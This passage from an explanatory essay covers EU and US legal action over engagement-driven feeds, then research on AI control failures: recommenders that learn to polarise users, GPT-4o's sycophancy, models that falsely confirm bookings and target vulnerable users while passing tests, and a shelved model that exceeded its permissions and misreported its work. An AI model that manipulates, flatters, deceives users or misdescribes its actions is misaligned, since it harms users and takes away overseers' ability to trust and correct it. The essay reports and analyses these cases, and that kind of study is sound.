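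The most recent finding concerns the ranking more directly. On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission described "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing people more of what they have interacted with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. If someone repeatedly watches weight-loss videos, TikTok's system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). This is an official description of a proxy failing, since people don't always want more of what they watch. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

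These findings are all preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply before it decides whether to fine them. The Commission is still investigating whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommender systems also create rabbit holes. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) notes that the TikTok findings also matter for other large platforms with similar feeds.

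A platform can break Article 34 of the European law by failing to assess a risk properly, even if nobody knows how to remove that risk. A company that stopped studying a harm, as Meta did when it ended its deactivation research, could therefore be in breach because it knew too little about that harm. The rule gives companies a reason to measure harm, which might eventually help them control it as well.

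The Commission wants Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", which is hardly more measurable than what New Mexico requested. In the earlier example of two posts, cutting the weight on comments from 10 to 9 would make the ranking less engagement-oriented, but post A would still rank above post B, with a score of 1.10 against 0.96.

| Feature | New Mexico's order to Meta | Multistate settlement with Meta | What the Commission wants from Meta |
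|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the apps | At most 90 hours a month | Daily cap and pauses | Effective breaks |
| Notifications | None at night or in school hours, with exceptions | None in weekday school hours | Named as a concern |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Limited | – |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change | – | Off by default |
| Ranking | No general change | – | "Less engagement-oriented" |

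The entries for New Mexico and the settlement apply to minors. The American remedies are most specific about features around the feed and barely address how Meta ranks posts. The Commission's proposal goes further, but Meta can still contest it.

### Do the verdicts treat editing as a defect?

Critics of these cases argue that courts are treating editorial decisions as product defects. A newspaper also chooses its front-page stories partly to attract readers, and nobody can sue it for being too engaging. On this view, infinite scroll is harmless in itself, because an endless feed of dull videos would addict no one. A lawsuit about scrolling is therefore really about the posts, which other people wrote and the law protects.

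Biedscheid replied that Section 230 didn't apply because the state's claim concerned the effects of Meta's own design. He cited *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous behaviour. This reasoning works well for some features, such as notifications, which can wake a child at 3 a.m. whatever they contain, and like counts, which Meta itself adds to posts. It is weaker for ranking, because ranking only determines which posts people see.

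Biedscheid also cited *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a video of a "blackout challenge". The appeals court held that the algorithm's choices were TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, didn't protect them. But treating those choices as the company's own expression strengthens its claim to First Amendment protection. Biedscheid's judgment reflects this tension, since he held Meta liable partly for how its algorithms behave but decided that he probably couldn't order it to change them.

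In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed according to its own standards as protected expression, but didn't decide whether the same applies to algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. A company that insists its feed merely reflects what users do therefore weakens its case that it is acting as an editor. Real feeds combine editorial choices with responses to user behavior, since people choose the weights and write rules about spam and violence while a model predicts clicks.

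*Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) raises a different legal objection, arguing that the European Commission's announcement about Meta has a "contestable legal basis" and is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

The other main criticism is that the verdicts rest on disputed science. Meta's experts are right that researchers haven't reached a consensus, and the National Academies committee reached a similarly cautious conclusion about adolescents as a whole. The court answered that the legal standard is different. Under New Mexico's jury instructions, a cause must be a significant link to the harm, but it needn't be the only explanation or the nearest in time. Judges also have to decide with the evidence available and can't wait for a better study, as scientists can.

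That answer justifies some parts of the order better than others. The evidence that notifications disturb teenagers' sleep doesn't have to be very strong to justify turning them off at night, because the measure does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake. A payment of $567 million, mostly for treating conditions that have many causes, needs a more reliable estimate of how much Meta contributed to them. Biedscheid reduced the fund to reflect Meta's share of the market, but market share doesn't show how much harm each company causes. His own finding that Instagram causes more trouble in schools than more popular apps is a reason to doubt that Meta's share of the harm matches its share of the market.

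### Responsibility without control

A court can hold a company responsible for a harm without finding that the company knew how to prevent it. A factory owner can't avoid liability for pollution by proving that no suitable filter exists, because the owner could have run the factory differently or not at all. New Mexico's public nuisance statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, but its common law of nuisance doesn't. Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. He also wrote that Meta must prevent the burdens its activities place on society and, "when prevention is not possible", minimise them.

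There are good reasons for such a rule. The company chose to deploy the system, earns money from it, and is usually better able than a 13-year-old to study the danger. If lack of control were a complete defence, a company could reduce its legal risk by learning less about its own product.

For the same reasons, a verdict against a company isn't strong evidence for the incentive explanation. Meta could be liable for a ranking that its engineers sincerely tried to make safe, and a company that rejected a cheap and effective fix to protect its profits might win because the First Amendment protects its choice. The documents and testimony that a trial makes public are usually better evidence of why a harm occurred than the verdict.

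Biedscheid applied the same reasoning to Meta's AI chatbots. Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet it expressed what he called "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using the chatbots as instructed. He considered such misuse entirely foreseeable. His order requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and New Mexicans under 18, but doesn't specify how.

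## Whether AI systems have control problems of their own

In most of the cases so far, a recommender system did roughly what its operator rewarded. For example, a ranking that counted comments produced more of them, and the dispute was about whether the company could have rewarded something better. Some researchers expect another kind of failure, in which a system earns its reward in ways its operator didn't intend and may not notice, and a company with good motives would have this problem too.

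### Recommenders that plan ahead

An ordinary ranking score counts only the responses that a post is likely to get straight away. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, can instead reward it for a whole series of recommendations:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the engagement at one step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later steps count. If γ is 0, only the first step counts, but if γ is close to 1, the system can gain by giving up a click today to get several next week. Platforms have a good reason to count later engagement, since a misleading thumbnail wins a click now but may drive the viewer away later.

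Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender system can raise its future reward by shifting users towards those tastes. Stuart Russell had this possibility in mind when he warned about algorithms that make people more predictable.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a small simulation to test whether a system would learn to do this. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side make people keener on their own side, as some research on real users suggests, and capped the chance of a click at 75%.

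Showing this user only left-wing posts would earn about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the chance of a left-wing click to the cap, showing those eight first and then 22 left-wing posts would earn about 17 clicks (8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75). The trained system learned a similar strategy. It first tested the user's reactions, then mostly recommended posts the user disliked, and spent the second half of the session on posts the user now liked more. It did the same with right-wing users, with the sides reversed, but not with centrists, because it had no way to polarise them.

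A much cruder system, which recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the most successful source, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the more sophisticated system converged on polarising users even though safer strategies were available. But about three of the cruder system's ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so it polarised some users by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a harmless strategy would earn.

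Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured changes in users' tastes directly, which is possible only in a simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably and were therefore easier to engage. The table compares how engaging users found the recommended items at the time with how engaging they would have found them if their tastes had never changed.

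| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement judged by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving almost everyone to the same tastes. Its recommendations were worth nothing by the standards users had started with. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, so a company that could use it would have a commercial reason not to.

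Making a system short-sighted may not be enough either. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which one move earns half a point more than the other but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A short-sighted system should always choose that move, and with ordinary training it did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of these systems learned to give up the immediate half-point. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but the selection favoured copies whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards.

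They found something similar in a simulated news service where reading about a topic increased users' interest in it. Selection made the recommender better at predicting clicks and also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Rotating the copies between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from its earlier influence, worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

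Krueger and colleagues conclude that choosing a metric doesn't fully specify what a system will do, because the training method also affects how the system pursues that metric. This adds to the control explanation, since even a company with a good proxy could get unwanted behaviour by changing how it trains its recommender.

### The evidence from real platforms

In all three simulations, the recommender could change users and gain by doing so. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of every real setting. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed far more polarisation than was found in the 2020 experiments on Facebook, where months of altered feeds had no detectable effect on political attitudes. If real people's opinions are that hard to change, a recommender has little to gain from trying to change them.

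Platforms do use this kind of training. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that improved the performance of real systems, and *KLAN* (2025), a paper about the Chinese video app Kuaishou, treats reinforcement learning as an established industrial technique. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Carroll and Krueger co-wrote, argues that manipulative behaviour "may have been learned in real systems". It adds that a company that keeps retraining and adjusting a short-sighted recommender may unintentionally select for long-term manipulation. The mechanism is the same as in Krueger and colleagues' game, except that engineers would do the selecting.

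But researchers haven't shown that a deployed recommender learned to change its users' tastes because doing so helped it meet its objective. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains why this would be hard to show. If someone watches more and more football, the recommender may have discovered an existing interest, the person may have developed a new one independently, or the recommender may have created it. The viewing records could look the same in all three cases.

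To study whether long-term recommenders change users' tastes, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender that optimizes for either short-term or long-term results. After several months, it would offer everyone the same varied selection of videos. If the long-term group's choices were more alike and easier to predict than the other group's, the recommender probably changed their tastes. Only the platforms can run this experiment at scale.

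The most relevant field evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studied a large short-video platform's failed attempt to help people sleep. The platform had celebrities record messages urging viewers to go to bed, and between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its overall use was 2.18% higher. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

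According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The reminders filled this gap, viewers responded, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. If they are right, the system detected an existing preference rather than creating one, so the experiment isn't an example of user tampering.

This is still a failure of control, because the platform's official aim was to reduce late-night use and its own recommender learned the wrong thing from the campaign. A company that profits from viewing may not have minded the result much. But once engineers know about the problem, they could try leaving responses to the reminders out of the training data, much as X ignores negative reactions from outside the home feed.

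### OpenAI's sycophancy failure

Chatbots learn from human approval more directly than feeds do. In April 2025 this led to the best-documented case of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the case, which involved GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

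OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and the weights on these signals affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

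Separate tests can miss this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two changes each have the effect of adding 0.3 to the weight on approval.

| Changes made | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| Either one | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Honest |
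| Both | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested either change alone would see honest answers still winning.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and other teams were researching related problems. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests liked it, but this was weak reassurance because users' liking for agreeable answers was part of the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released it.

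OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

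OpenAI probably did not want a flattering chatbot, since it withdrew this one within four days and its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Neither the training signal nor the A/B test identified the flattery as a problem, as the control explanation predicts. But commercial priorities probably affected the decision to launch. OpenAI's own experts had warned it, and it could have waited a few weeks to investigate. It has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

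Researchers disagree about how much of the problem a better training method would solve. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that users' immediate approval and commercial pressure to keep people using a chatbot reinforce each other. Even without that pressure, developers would struggle to train for well-being, because the results of good advice arrive weeks later and are hard to trace to a particular answer. Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, agree that short-term satisfaction is a poor proxy for well-being but don't think that training methods are the only cause of harm from long-term use.

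### Training on users' approval

OpenAI's failure involved several changes at once. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already isolated one of them in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

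The conversations covered four situations: people wanting support for something harmful, people undecided about a risky action, people asking political questions, and people trying to book a trip with a tool that didn't work. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. When a booking failed, the model often falsely confirmed it. The simulated user couldn't see the error, so it gave the false confirmation a good rating.

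In another version, only 2% of the users seeking support would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their descriptions and gave everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding conversations designed to teach safe behaviour improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when these conversations made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of making the trip, which is harder to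 recognise as misconduct.

No company profited from this behaviour, and the researchers were trying to prevent it, so these results support the control explanation more clearly than OpenAI's failure does. Their main weakness is that the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The 2% result makes this less of a problem, because it requires only that a few real people would respond in the same way. The models are also now old.

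Developers still have a financial incentive to train on user ratings, which cost them almost nothing, rather than on the judgments of paid reviewers, who are expensive. Williams and colleagues note that paid reviewers are harder to manipulate, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete at writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In each contest, 20 simulated readers compared two messages based on the same product description, candidate biography or news article. The model then learned from the winning message and, in one version of the training, also from the readers' stated reasons. The researchers had told the models to remain truthful, and they used another language model to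 check the messages for false or misleading claims.

The table shows the results when the models learned from readers' reasons as well as their choices. The second column gives the share of contests won against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
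| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise the result for Qwen's social media posts, in which disinformation rose by 189%. This is a relative increase from a low starting point, and more than 95% of the posts still had no disinformation that the checker could find. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition doesn't always reward falsehood. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

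The sales gains also appeared with human readers. When El and Zou showed people pitches from Llama before and after training, people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

A seller who used such a model might get more misleading pitches without asking for them, or even after forbidding them, which is a control problem. El and Zou also argue that sellers have little reason to look for this problem, because most of the harm falls on the misled customers. In this respect their experiment resembles engagement ranking, where a flawed proxy causes the harm and the company's incentives help it persist.

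### A model its developer chose not to release

Behaviour that made the product worse for its developer is the hardest to explain by incentives. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that engagement-based recommenders follow their operator's intentions. In September 2026, OpenAI had a model that did not follow the company's intentions.

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The model was supposed to do more complex tasks with less help from people, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

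In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done. AI developers also reported in 2026 that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorised.

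Customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to prevent this behaviour. If it had known a quick and reliable fix, using it would presumably have been cheaper than abandoning a planned launch. The decision to abandon the launch is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI could not correct the model in time. It isn't conclusive, since the account comes from OpenAI, which also benefits from appearing cautious.

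### Haste as an incentive

One reply is that even these failures come from incentives, because competition encourages developers to release models quickly and spend too little on safeguards. California made part of this argument when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that harm caused by the company's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on that allegation.

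The reply is persuasive about releases. A developer can always wait, so if it releases a model it knows is unreliable, the resulting harm is partly due to that choice. OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o fits this description, since some testers had raised concerns.

It is less persuasive about why the models misbehave. Blaming incentives for every harm that a company could have avoided by not releasing a product rules out the control explanation for everything on the market. A fairer test is whether OpenAI could have built a similarly useful model that stayed within its permissions. If known methods would have achieved this and OpenAI didn't pay for them, its incentives are to blame. If nobody knows how to do it, a company that moved more slowly and spent more would have had the same unreliable model, though it might have discovered the problem sooner.

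Past underinvestment complicates this test. OpenAI may have had no fix in September 2026 because the whole industry had spent too little looking for one. Vendrov and Nixon argued similarly that no single company has enough reason to invent recommenders that serve users' considered wishes. On this view, a missing technique also results from incentives, but those of an industry over many years. Fining one developer wouldn't supply the technique, but public funding for research might.

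If developers that spend more on safeguards had similarly capable agents that exceeded their permissions much less often, low spending would be a likely cause of the problem. If spending made little difference, the limit would more likely be technical. This comparison would require every developer to use the same tests and disclose what it spends on safeguards.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. This concern applies whichever explanation is right. OpenAI judged its own product against its own standard, and a company under more financial pressure might have lowered that standard.

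### Will control get harder?

Narayanan and a fellow computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, expect people to keep control of AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades and remained tools. They think organisations can keep control without making the model perfectly trustworthy, by limiting what a system can access, monitoring it, and giving it important work only after it has done well at less important work. Businesses also have a reason to do this, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

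The sycophancy failure and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fit this view fairly well. The developer noticed the sycophancy within days and reversed it, and it noticed the problem with Astra before release. The argument about business incentives also explains why social media went differently. Advertisers were the paying customers, and a feed that kept a teenager awake still worked well for them. Companies that buy AI agents suffer directly when an agent ignores its instructions, although an agent can also harm people who never bought it.

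Other researchers expect control to become harder as systems become more capable. Williams and colleagues think stronger training methods would make manipulation more effective, because the underlying problem is imperfect feedback, which a better optimiser exploits more fully. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the extra influence on users appeared only once a recommender was fairly accurate, so tests of weaker versions would have missed it. GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model, also did worse than an older one.

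None of this establishes a trend. The news service was a toy system, and one disappointing model doesn't show that the next will be worse. When Williams and colleagues trained for rewards up to ten steps ahead, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They blame the weakness of their method, which may be right, but the prediction about stronger methods is still unconfirmed.

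Much of the disagreement is about whether tests will keep finding problems before they do serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach can tolerate an unreliable model as long as people know where it is unreliable and restrict it accordingly. But Williams and colleagues' model passed standard tests while mistreating 2% of its users, and a sycophantic model passed OpenAI's tests before staff recognised the problem within days of release. These failures are a reason to limit what systems may do, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Together with the unauthorised actions of 2026, they are also a reason to doubt that developers will always know which limits they need.

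### From recommenders to general systems

Recommenders are useful evidence about more general AI because companies have run them for years, with billions of users and strong reasons to understand them. They show that a system can cause harm without planning anything. In 2025, OpenAI had trouble with a flawed proxy and short A/B tests, long after Facebook and YouTube had run into similar problems.

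Recommender systems are poor evidence about how dangerous a general AI system could become. A recommender chooses from posts other people have written, and it affects the world only when someone looks at a screen. If it fails, the company can switch to a chronological feed the same day. An AI agent can write its own material and act through other software, so a mistake may have consequences before anyone reads its output. The weak effects that researchers found when they changed people's feeds are therefore not a reason to think agents are safe.

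General AI systems are easier to control than recommender systems in one respect, because they follow instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI reduced its model's sycophancy overnight by rewriting the system prompt, whereas Facebook's engineers couldn't tell a ranking model to stop rewarding arguments and had to look for weights that would do so. But instructions don't always work. El and Zou found that models became more misleading even when told to be truthful.

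A recommender's actions are also simple to check, because an investigator can list the posts it showed and the order they appeared in. An agent's work on a long task is harder to check, and people who are short of time will be tempted to rely on the agent's own summary. GPT-6.1 Astra's summaries of its work were less accurate than its predecessor's.
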